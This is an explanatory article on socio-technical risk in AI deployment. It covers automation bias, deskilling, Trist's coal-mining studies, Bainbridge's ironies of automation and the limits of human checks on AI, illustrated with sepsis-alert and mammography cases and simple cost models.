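# Socio-technical risk in AI deployment: over-reliance, lost skills and the limits of technical controls

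## What socio-technical risk is

Socio-technical risk is the risk of harm from the way people, technology, tasks and organisations work together, and not only from the failure of one of them. Human-factors researchers and safety engineers studied it in cockpits and chemical plants for decades before hospitals and offices began to use AI. When an organisation installs an AI system, staff check some things less, act on outputs they did not produce, and stop practising tasks that the software now does. Researchers in both fields argue that technical safeguards alone cannot remove the resulting risks.

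An episode at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, contains most of the elements of socio-technical risk. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, a nurse named Adam Hart was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*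 reports instead that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids. The hospital would not discuss the case, but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it.

Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis, and the alert may well have been right. Hart objected to the treatment. The danger came from the combination of the alert, a standing protocol that turned it into an order, and a supervisor who enforced the order despite what Hart had seen at the bedside.

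That combination is a socio-technical system. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) defines such a system by the interdependence of its social and technical elements, which include operators, organisational structures, work processes and the outside environment, as well as hardware and software. These systems can behave in ways that nobody could predict from their parts, and small disturbances can have large effects. In one of the paper's examples, a minor sensor glitch and an operator's slight doubt about the AI together lead the operator to ignore a critical warning.

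Flehmig and colleagues' case study is a station that fuels ships with liquid hydrogen, where an AI system warns the control room that leaking gas is about to become flammable. Engineers can add software that monitors the AI and screens its inputs. The standard risk calculation, which lists accident scenarios with their likelihoods and consequences, then typically shows a lower risk. But the calculation has no term for whether the operators understand the warnings or whether managers reward speed over caution. The researchers propose a multiplier for this, running from just above 0 to 2, with values over 1 for a poor fit between AI, operators and organisation. The case study is qualitative, so it does not yet give the multiplier a value.

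The added monitoring software is a technical control, a safeguard built into the AI system or its software. In Hart's emergency room, a technical control might be a more accurate sepsis model, a confidence score beside the alert, or a rule that withholds the fluid order when dialysis is in the patient's record. That rule could have prevented the argument if somebody had thought of dialysis patients beforehand and the record was up to date.

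### Errors in relying on automation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes automation bias as the tendency of users "to overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information". An older definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, emphasizes the mental shortcut of using the automated cue as a replacement for "vigilant information seeking and processing". The older definition better fits errors that people make because the machine was silent. In such cases, the person may have no contradictory information to discount, because they never looked for it.

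Researchers therefore distinguish two errors. In a commission error, a person acts on automated advice that is wrong. Hart would have come close to one if he had given the fluids and harmed his patient, though the bad instruction came from the protocol attached to the alert. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists missed more cancers, and spent less time looking at them, when the AI had wrongly marked the image as clear.

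Complacency concerns monitoring rather than the decision itself. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives three conditions that most definitions share: a person is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than some proper rate, and performs worse as a result. The proper rate is hard to determine. Someone who spot-checks one output in fifty from a system that almost never errs may be using their time well, and a single missed failure does not prove otherwise. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded from a review of experiments that complacency appears when other manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

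*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Under a slightly stricter definition, over-reliance is following an output when the person would have done better without it, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring an output that would have improved the decision. If a doctor accepts a wrong AI diagnosis but would have made the same mistake unaided, that is over-reliance under the first definition but not the second, because relying on the AI did not make the decision worse. For the same reason, how often people agree with an AI is a poor measure of whether they rely on it well.

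Parasuraman and Riley defined the field's standard terms for these failures in 1997. *Use* means that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing automation, which they said is commonly caused by false alarms. It is easy to underestimate how many alarms will be false. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that an alarm catches 9 of the 10 but also goes off for a tenth of the others. It will sound 108 times, and 99 of those alerts will be false. Nurses who learn from experience to dismiss such an alarm will sometimes dismiss a real case. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false and that his colleagues have trouble trusting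 them.

Parasuraman and Riley added a fourth term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate a function without properly considering how this affects human performance. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so a failure that looks like an operator's bad habit may have started with the decision to buy the system.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Overtrust is trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Either can lead to inappropriate reliance, but people also rely on systems they doubt because they are busy or a rule obliges them to. For example, Mitchell's hospital requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, whatever they think of it.

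Deskilling, the loss of a skill after automation takes over its practice, happens more slowly. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for running teams of people and AI, describes senior staff who catch the AI's errors well at first but whose detection rate "declines silently" over months of reduced practice. While the AI works, its output hides the loss. The loss shows up in unassisted performance, which is how well someone does the task without the AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became worse at finding tumours without AI after some months of working with it, but warn that it is hard to tell a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change.

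### Three ways to discount expert judgement

Expert judgement is worth protecting partly because it draws on information that the software lacks. Ziad Obermeyer, a professor of health policy at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models mostly analyse electronic records, while clinicians also see how a patient walks and answers questions. That information can go unused in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

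A person may abandon a correct judgment after seeing wrong AI output. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was wrong, even very experienced radiologists gave the correct answer far less often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice to pathologists, describes a more specific measure: the rate at which people who first judged a case correctly change their answer after seeing the AI's wrong one.

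A person may also ignore a colleague's correct view. Hart never doubted his own reading, but the charge nurse, who had not found the catheter, set it aside. An outside observer cannot tell whether the nurse did so because of automation bias or ordinary obedience to a protocol, and the nurse may not have known either.

An organisation may also override its staff's judgment by rule. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the algorithm had not taken her patient's leukaemia into account. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol once the system flagged a patient, unless a physician approved an override. The rule gives the alert force whether or not anyone believes it.

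These problems need different remedies. Training clinicians to trust their own observations might help a radiologist who is unsure about a mammogram. It would not have helped Hart or Beebe, who already trusted their observations but lacked the authority to act on them. Overriding an expert is also not always a mistake, since experts can be wrong, and sepsis protocols exist because delayed treatment can kill.

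### The claim in two strengths

The weak form of the claim is that technical controls are not enough. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) defend it in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common accuracy score for models), drawing on the study of past disasters. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, so in their view accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Benchmark scores, alignment training, adversarial testing, filters and guardrails all improve or test components. Kroll and colleagues consider good component performance necessary for responsible design, but not enough to establish safety.

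Taken literally, the weak form is easy to accept, because no safeguard of any kind is perfect. Bengio and colleagues say that no combination of safeguards for general-purpose AI, including organisational ones, is perfectly reliable. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, conclude from cases in driving, aviation and air defence that keeping a "human-in-the-loop" cannot prevent all accidents. The weak form becomes worth arguing about when it means that the remaining risk is large, and that changes to training, authority or workload would reduce it where further technical work would not. That version would be wrong if better models steadily removed the harm while people went on working as before.

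The strong form of the claim is that a technical improvement can make the whole system less safe. Bainbridge (1983) made an earlier, related observation that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* develops a similar idea in a small mathematical model. A recruiter deciding whether a candidate is suitable can either follow an AI's score or spend effort to learn the truth. A recruiter who weighs effort against accuracy checks only when the score leaves enough doubt. A more precise AI leaves less doubt, so the recruiter checks fewer cases.

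The table applies the model's equations to one simple case where half the candidates are suitable and checking costs a tenth of the value of a correct decision.

| AI correct on its own | Cases the recruiter checks | Recruiter and AI correct together |
|---|---|---|
| 75.0% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% |

From the first row to the second, the AI improves a great deal, but the recruiter and AI together do slightly worse. This is because the recruiter leaves about three times as many decisions unchecked, which outweighs the lower risk of error in each. By the third row, the AI is good enough to make up the loss. The dip is small in this example and depends on the assumption that effort always reveals the truth, although Dell'Acqua argues that the basic tension remains without that assumption. The recruiter in the model is acting sensibly, because they value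 the saved effort more than the lost accuracy, though an employer or a patient who bears the errors may disagree. In Dell'Acqua's field experiment, professional recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately than those with the worse one. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* notes that he wants designers to plan for how people will respond, rather than deploy worse AI.

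*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a more conditional result. In its model, a worker divides limited capacity among projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability accurately, a more capable AI always raises total output. If the worker overestimates it, output can fall over some range as the AI improves, because the worker withdraws effort too quickly. If the worker underestimates it, output still rises, but more slowly. The apparent conflict with Dell'Acqua, whose recruiter understands the AI perfectly well, arises because the two models measure different outcomes. Qi and Wang add up successes across all projects, so a worker who finishes many more projects slightly less carefully has higher total output. Dell'Acqua measures accuracy per decision, which is closer to what a patient in an emergency room cares about.

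*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) considers people who accept an AI's confident answers and work out the doubtful cases themselves. An AI that gains accuracy mainly on the doubtful cases helps them little, since they would have solved those anyway. Even if people stay vigilant, a model with lower overall accuracy can serve them better if it is more dependable on the answers they accept. This is one argument for joint optimisation, which means designing the technology and the human work together.

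The strong form of the claim is that better AI can do harm, not that it usually does, so one well-documented case would establish it. No single kind of study can settle how often such harm happens or how bad it is. Dratsch and colleagues showed that wrong advice misleads radiologists, but, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, they did not compare the results with reading without AI, so their experiment cannot show whether the AI made readers better or worse overall. That would take a trial with an unaided group. Deskilling takes months to appear, and detecting it requires a test with the AI switched off. A laboratory study in which each reader works alone will not reveal a rule like the one Beebe faced. Accident reports do describe such rules, but they cover only the occasions when something went wrong.

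## The theoretical case for designing people and technology together

The theoretical case has two main sources. One is a set of studies in British coal mines, where the same machines gave very different results depending on how the miners organised their work. The other is a short 1983 paper on industrial control rooms, which examines the jobs left for people after engineers have automated everything they can.

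### Two ways to work a coal face

In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a British centre for research on groups and organisations, began fieldwork in the newly nationalised coal industry. Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absence averaged 20%.

In *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, Trist and Bamforth (1951) studied how mechanised longwall working affected miners. Before mechanisation, small groups had taken responsibility for the whole cycle of work at the coal face. The new method replaced them with crews of about 40, spread along a much longer face. The work ran in a fixed order over three shifts. One shift undercut the coal and blasted it loose, the next shovelled it onto a conveyor, and the third moved the conveyor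 forward for the next day. Each man had one task, and supervisors took over the coordination that the groups had handled.

That paper founded the field, but it deals with the conventional longwall, not the alternative. Bamforth, a former miner, had gone back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found self-managing groups working short faces in a new seam, with low absence and high output. According to Trist, the regional coal board feared such groups would weaken managers' control. It stopped the research, objected to any mention of the groups in the 1951 paper, and said they could never work on a longwall. The researchers later found self-managing groups working longwalls in Durham, under a system known locally as composite working.

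In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared a conventional and a composite longwall at neighbouring pits. Both had the same cutting technology and tasks.

| | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the team | 38 | 41 |
| Separate pay groups | 14 | 1 |
| Main tasks each man worked at, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Filling shifts that ended behind schedule | 69% | 5% |
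| Possible shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Tons per man per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67% (78% allowing for poorer haulage) | 95% |

On the conventional face, the men who cut the coal were paid by the yard and did not mind leaving some of it for others to dig out. The men who shovelled were paid by the ton and took little care in setting the roof supports, which the next shift had to move. About a third of all time at the face went on ancillary work, most of which one group had created for another. Nobody objected much, because the extra work was paid. A group that finished early could not start the next task because it belonged to another group, so lost time was hard to make up.

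The composite team shared one pay packet equally, and its members could do several jobs. A shift that finished early carried on with the next task. The team ran for 65 weeks without missing a cut, while the conventional team lasted 12 weeks, usually with reinforcements.

The raw tonnages overstate the difference because the composite face had thicker coal. Its team produced 51% more per man, but measured against what each face could have yielded, the lead was 42%, or 22% with an allowance for haulage. Trist and colleagues concede that one pair of faces can establish the direction of the effect but not its size, and that the best conventional faces probably outproduced the worst composite ones. The composite team had also chosen its own members, so it may have attracted better miners. It had a different pay scheme too, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of shared pay from that of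 shared work.

A second comparison involved two composite teams working adjacent faces under the same pay agreement. The men in one mostly kept to a single job, while those in the other rotated freely. The rotating team consistently extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. When the work became heavier, one-day absences doubled in the team with fixed jobs and hardly changed in the other. Organisation therefore seems to have mattered independently of pay, though the difference in output between two such similar teams was small.

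The historians Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, find that miners' autonomy survived new machines and new payment systems, and that miners lost it only when full automation brought surveillance of their work. This complicates the earlier idea that machines destroyed their autonomy.

### Joint optimisation

Trist writes that engineers at the time designed whatever organisation the technology seemed to require. Managers then tried to make up for the harm to workers with better pay or friendlier supervision. The Tavistock researchers instead proposed looking for the "best match" between the technical and social systems, and this idea became joint optimisation.

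A hospital choosing between two alarms needs to know how staff will respond to alerts as well as how the software performs. Suppose the sepsis alarm described earlier, which catches 9 of 10 cases but also goes off for 99 patients without sepsis, has a rival that catches only 7 of the 10 but gives 20 false alarms. If a nurse takes a quick look after each alert and decides what to do, the first alarm is probably the better purchase. If hospital rules require intravenous fluids after every alert, the first alarm leads to 99 patients getting treatment they do not need, and the second may be safer.

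More generally, suppose the result depends on a technology *T* and a way of working *W*. Choosing the best *T* for the present *W*, then adjusting *W* to fit, can never beat the best combination of the two. It does worse whenever the first choice locks in one technology and a different one, paired with a different way of working, would have given a better result. This follows mathematically and needs no field evidence. The empirical question is how often the best technology depends on the organisation, and how much difference that makes to the result.

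The coal studies do not answer that question, although people often cite them as if they did. Both faces used the same machines, so the comparison shows that organisation matters once the technology is in place. It did not test whether a different machine would have suited the composite team better.

### Principles for design

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, turned this research into nine design principles in 1976 and revised them in 1987. The principle of compatibility, as *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD* explains it, is that an organisation that wants people to participate must let them help design their own jobs. Minimal critical specification means that designers should fix only what is essential. Psych Safety's *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design* explains that the reason is to leave the method to the people doing the work. Cherns also held that whoever first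 meets a variance, or departure from what should happen, should control it as close as possible to its origin. Morita's (森田, 2007) Japanese history of these principles, *ソシオ・テクニカル・デザインの原則の展開と今日的意義*, also lists information flow and "power and authority".

The two sepsis cases broke several of these principles. The essential requirement was speed, so the protocols needed only to require that someone assess the patient within a few minutes, but they also specified the treatment. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who knew that the algorithm had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia, was the first to encounter the error, but only a physician could approve an override. For AI that writes text, controlling errors at their origin would mean that the person who asked for a draft checks its facts and references, rather than a manager who signs off forty drafts at the end of the week. The person who asked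 for the draft knows what it was for and is much closer to the source of any errors.

Clegg's principles of 2000 update the list for computer-based work. They start from the idea that "design is systemic". They include controlling problems at source, treating the division of tasks between people and machines as an explicit choice, and evaluating a system after it goes into use, which organisations often skip.

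The principles give no way to tell how much specification is enough. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variability in human performance is an asset that most of the field's solutions depend on, and that the field is wrong to treat it as a liability. Adam Hart's refusal to start the fluids was useful variability. But the delay when a tired nurse fails to recognise sepsis is also variability, and hospitals adopted protocols to get rid of it. The advice to specify "no more than is essential" helps only someone who already knows what is essential, and finding that out takes outcome data.

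### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* concerns plants where a computer controls an industrial process and a human operator deals with abnormal conditions. Bainbridge argues that designers who consider the operator unreliable try to automate as much as possible, but their own mistakes become a major source of operating problems. They also leave the operator with whatever proved too hard to automate, which is an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support for doing them.

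Besides these leftover tasks, the operator has to monitor the system and take over when it fails, which requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Yet operators usually take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than normal running.

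Knowledge also fades without use. People most easily remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Operators also need a current picture of the plant. In manually controlled plants, they sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but an operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have time to do this.

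Monitoring is no easier. Even highly motivated people can watch a display on which almost nothing happens for only about half an hour, so the plant needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that operators have what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than they do, since they then have no good basis for judging whether a particular decision is right.

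The last irony, which follows from the others, is that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training because they give people the least practice.

### From the control room to AI advice and text

Some of this applies directly to AI. A system that handles routine cases leaves people to deal with the unusual ones after less routine practice. Bainbridge also wrote briefly about computers that give advice, and observed that an operator who follows advice reacts more slowly and gets no practice in being "intelligent". A junior lawyer or programmer who starts each task from an AI draft is in a similar position, though evidence from later studies of lost skills is needed to establish whether the same thing happens to them.

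Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", which applies more strongly to generated text than it did to chemical plants. A control system can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A false citation from a language model can be as confidently worded as a real one, so nothing in the text prompts the reader to check it.

Other steps in Bainbridge's argument depend on the control room. Losing fine manual timing matters little to someone editing a report. Many office decisions can wait an hour, and a bad draft can be thrown away, but nobody can switch off an aircraft in flight. The half-hour limit on attention applies to watching for rare events. A person who reviews documents one at a time has something to do at each step, and if the AI errs in one document out of ten, errors are not rare. Reading screening mammograms, where cancers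 are uncommon, is closer to the original case. So is supervising AI agents that work by themselves for long periods. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog post, applies Bainbridge's paper to this arrangement. An agent's supervisor may have to take over a half-finished job without the running knowledge they would have gained by doing it themselves.

Whether checking an AI's work is an "impossible task" also depends on the kind of work. Checking is sometimes much easier than producing. A programmer can run AI-written code against tests, and a lawyer can look up a cited case. Organisations may also adopt AI because it is faster or cheaper than their staff rather than better, in which case the staff can judge its work if they have time. The irony is strongest where the AI outperforms the person and no quick test exists, as with a difficult diagnosis.

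Bainbridge's final irony has a limit, which also limits the claim that better AI can do harm. As in Dell'Acqua's recruiter model, a better AI can make the joint result worse for a while because people check less. But once the AI alone makes fewer errors than the person and the older AI made together, the result is better even if nobody checks anything. A large enough improvement therefore always outweighs the lost vigilance, provided the organisation doesn't start using the AI for riskier work. This reasoning also does not cover outages, when someone out of practice has to do the whole job alone.

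*Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* traces the ironies to the premise that no system can be free of the possibility of failure. This premise is enough to support the weaker claim that technical controls are not sufficient, but it does not show that the remaining failures are frequent or serious.

### Criticisms of the theory

One complaint, made by Walker (2008) in *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory*, is that the meaning of "sociotechnical" is often unclear and the word risks becoming a buzzword. If any good result counts as a good fit between people and technology, and any bad result as a poor fit, then joint optimisation can only explain results after the event, not predict them.

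A related complaint is that researchers seldom test socio-technical designs against alternatives. *Designing Socio-Technical Systems*, which applies Clegg's principles to a customer-service system, says that designers need a new branch of systems science before they can compare options by their expected performance. In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, Salmon, Read and colleagues also discuss reliability, validity and prediction among their field's long-standing problems. Researchers continue to extend the frameworks. For example, *Human factors in the age of AI* (Vatn and Myklebust, 2026) adapts a framework about humans, technology and organisations to AI, but it is a theoretical introduction and does not test the framework.

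A more practical objection is that most organisations buy AI ready-made and cannot redesign it. This rules out full joint optimisation and makes Cherns's compatibility principle hard to follow, since the future users had no part in designing the product. But organisations can design the work around the product, as the Durham miners did with machines they had not designed. A hospital that cannot change a sepsis model can still decide who responds to an alert and whether that person may overrule it.

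Getting such changes to last is harder, and remedies that depend on managers giving up control may work in a trial and still fail as policy. According to Trist, the National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham results but had other priorities and did nothing to spread the method. At a textile mill in Ahmedabad, India, weavers in the automatic sheds kept their self-managing groups for decades, while the non-automatic sheds drifted back to conventional working after training lapsed and new managers arrived. An experiment in an American coal mine produced good results and led to a second self-managing section, but the method could not spread to the whole mine because miners outside the experiment resented the privileges of those in it.

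The broadest criticism comes from within human-factors research. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, argue that the discipline is losing credibility. They cite, among other problems, ill-defined concepts, unrealistic laboratory experiments, little open data and almost no influence on how companies build automation. Their main example is Tesla, which expanded its driver-assistance software despite years of warnings from the field, with "no indication of a significant increase in fatal accidents".

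Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, accuse them of cherry-picking, pointing to recalls and documented deaths involving Teslas. They also note that American law does not require carmakers to release detailed accident data, so nobody can properly compare Autopilot with manual driving under similar conditions. If so, the Tesla case supports neither side, because a list of deaths does not give a rate, and the absence of a signal is weak evidence when nobody has collected the data. Endsley and Sasangohar also cite Waymo, which went straight to full automation because of the known problems with partial automation. This shows that the research can influence a company, but Waymo responded by removing the human driver, which is largely a technical solution.

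The dispute over concepts centres on situation awareness, roughly a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Endsley and Sasangohar cite a meta-analysis by Endsley of 243 studies, in which 89% of those using objective measures found that situation awareness predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. In their rejoinder, *Ergonomics and human factors*, de Winter and Eisma (2025) prefer another meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.26. Squaring these correlations shows that situation awareness accounts for about 21% of the variation in performance in the first meta-analysis and 7% in the second. De Winter and Eisma add that self-ratings of almost anything correlate with performance at 0.2 to 0.5, so even the higher figure would not prove that situation awareness is a distinct concept. This is a reasonable objection. Their original paper also lists complacency among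 the field's doubtful terms. Studies of AI can avoid much of this dispute by counting missed errors and wrong decisions directly.

The charge that the field is irrelevant is less damaging to the theory, because companies can ignore a warning even when it is correct. Some defenders partly accept the charge. Salmon (2025) writes in *As some things fade, others amplify* that the field should be more relevant than ever but is not. Others point to the field's influence on safety standards, but De Winter and Eisma reply that regulation is a sign of activity and not necessarily of impact.

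Their most serious objection to the socio-technical approach is that systems thinking can lead to a position where "everything relates to everything and nothing is empirically testable". Joint optimisation can be tested, however. A hospital group could run old and new AI software, each with old and new rules for responding to alerts, in four comparable sets of wards. If the new rules helped equally with either version, the hospitals could choose software and rules separately, and joint optimisation would add nothing. If the benefit depended on the software, separate choices might miss the best combination. The coal researchers compared two ways of working with one set of machines, so they covered only two of the four combinations such a test needs.

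## Why a human check is not an independent safeguard

Bainbridge doubted that people could watch a reliable machine attentively for long. Organisations that deploy AI still tend to assign a person to catch its errors, and count that person as a second safeguard. A second safeguard adds less protection the more often it fails on the same cases as the first.

### Layers and independence

The psychologist James Reason gave safety engineers their best-known model of layered protection. An organisation places several defences, such as an alarm, a procedure and a supervisor, between a hazard and the people it could harm. Every defence has weaknesses, which Reason compared to the holes in slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are momentary mistakes by the people doing the work. Others come from what Reason called latent conditions, such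 as a staffing decision managers made years earlier.

The case for adding layers is that small probabilities multiply. If three defences each fail one time in ten, independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If one shared weakness causes all their failures, they fail together one time in ten, and the second and third defences add nothing. Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers therefore assumes that they fail independently. Reason's Swiss cheese model does not require this assumption, since one latent condition can open holes in several slices at once.

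For an AI system with a human reader behind it, the correct sum is:

missed cases = P(AI misses) × P(reader misses, given that the AI missed)

This assumes that the reader accepts every correct flag, so a case is missed only when both the AI and the reader miss it. The second term is the reader's miss rate on the cases the AI missed, which may be quite different from their overall miss rate.

In an eye-tracking study reported by AuntMinnie, the median reader missed 29% of the cancers that the AI had missed when reading without AI, and 61% when the AI had wrongly marked the images as clear. At those rates, if an AI misses 10% of the cancers in a batch of mammograms, 2.9% of all the cancers go undetected when the reader doesn't see the AI's answer and 6.1% when the reader does. The AI is equally accurate in both cases, so the increase comes from showing the reader its answer.

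The 10% is invented, and the reader figures come from a small study, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), which planted AI errors in 28 of its 60 test mammograms. Readers who see that many errors may be more suspicious of the AI than they would be in a clinic, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

Even the 2.9% may include some dependence, because a cancer that is hard for software to see may be hard for people too. Suppose readers working alone miss 15% of all cancers. If their misses were independent of the AI's 10%, the two together would miss 1.5% (10% times 15%). On these numbers, shared difficulty raises the loss to 2.9%, and seeing the AI's answer raises it to 6.1%. Hiding the AI's answer until the reader has decided would deal with the second increase but not the first, which calls for different evidence, such as another type of scan. The check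 is still worth having, since the AI alone would miss 10% and the reader alone 15%, but it is worth much less than it would be if their misses were independent.

The assumption that readers accept every correct flag overestimates them. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, radiologists who could use an AI at their discretion missed 57 of the roughly 530 fractures it had detected. If mammogram readers dismissed correct flags at that rate, they would miss almost another 10% of all cancers, more than they miss because the AI failed to flag them. Results for fractures may not carry over to cancers, but under-reliance could cause more missed cancers than over-reliance.

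That study also shows how hard it is to measure the errors that an AI and its human checker share. The AI made 68 errors and the radiologists made 76. They disagreed in 144 cases, exactly the sum of the two, so the study recorded no case in which both were wrong. The most likely explanation is that the researchers assumed the answer was correct whenever the AI and the radiologists agreed. If so, they could not have found shared errors, which matter most for judging a human check.

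A second reader does not restore independence if both readers see the same AI output. If each has a 61% miss rate, two readers would leave 3.7% of cancers undetected if their errors were independent, but 6.1% if they always overlooked the same ones. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper about how nuclear regulators review safety documents, Stein (2026) cites an experiment in which teams did no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag. Stein warns that each reviewer may assume somebody else has checked.

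### When checking is not worth the effort

So far, the reader has examined every case. In practice people also decide whether to check at all, and a simple model shows how a better AI can change that decision. A person who weighs the effort against the benefit to themselves checks an output only if

q · d · L > c

where *q* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check catches the error, *L* is the loss the checker bears if an error gets through, and *c* is the cost of checking. Let *d* be 0.8, *L* be 100 and *c* be 2.4. The two sides are equal when *q* is 3%, so the person checks an AI that errs more often than that and leaves a better one alone.

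Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time, and the people checking its work miss a fifth of its errors, so 1% of outputs are still wrong. If the organisation switches to an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, and people stop checking because it makes fewer errors, 2% of outputs will be wrong, twice as many as before.

The checker has acted sensibly, since their own burden per case, counting effort and the errors they answer for, has fallen from 3.4 to 2.0. But other people usually bear most of the harm. Suppose each uncaught error does 500 units of harm, of which the checker bears 100.

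| | AI wrong 5%, checked | AI wrong 2%, unchecked | AI wrong 2%, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that remain | 1% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Cost per case to the checker | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Total cost per case | 7.4 | 10 | 4.4 |

The best arrangement uses the better AI and keeps the human check, but the checker has no personal incentive to choose it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who made worse judgments about applications when they had the more accurate AI, may have faced a similar choice, although in this model the problem is caused by who bears the loss.

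The two calculations also interact. If seeing the AI's answer makes people worse at spotting its errors, *d* falls, and checking brings less benefit for the same effort. The mammogram readers caught 39% of the AI's misses. With *d* at 0.39, the error rate above which checking is worth the effort rises from 3% to about 6%, so a checker who knew this would stop checking even the AI that is wrong 5% of the time.

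People do not calculate like this, and they rarely know *q*. They learn it from experience, which for a good system consists mostly of checks that find nothing. Stein suggests that a review aid that is right 95% of the time may do the most damage after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats all outputs alike. A person who can tell which outputs are risky will check those and skip the rest, and may lose very little.

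In the model, the organisation could restore the check on the AI that is wrong 2% of the time by reducing the cost of checking from 2.4 to below 1.6, perhaps by linking each finding to its evidence. Or it could raise the loss the checker bears from 100 to above 150. Stein cites an experiment in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both omission and commission, while having to comply with a procedure did not protect them in the same way. That fits the model, since a form to sign adds to the cost of checking without necessarily making anyone care more about the result.

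A large enough technical improvement would also work, as with Dell'Acqua's recruiters. Here, an unchecked AI that is wrong less than about 1.5% of the time costs less in total than the original AI did.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Both calculations treat the AI and the reader as parts that either work or fail. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) partly because some accidents do not fit that description. STAMP treats safety as a control problem. Regulators, managers, operators and software must each keep something else within safe limits, using feedback and a picture of what is going on. An accident can happen because that picture is wrong or an instruction comes too late, even if no component has failed.

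Leveson's examples include the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The probable cause was a brief signal from sensors in the legs as they unfolded, which the software registered as touchdown, cutting the engines while the craft was still above the surface. The sensors behaved as engineers knew they might, and the software met its written requirements, so testing each part against its specification is not enough. The requirements can fairly be blamed, and the remedy would have been a software rule to ignore the early signal, so the example is not evidence that technical fixes don't work.

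STAMP's hazard analysis method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws who controls what, asks how each control action could be unsafe, and then looks for what could cause this. The hydrogen-fuelling tool described earlier can serve as an example. Flehmig and colleagues describe it in enough detail to sketch an STPA, though they did not carry one out.

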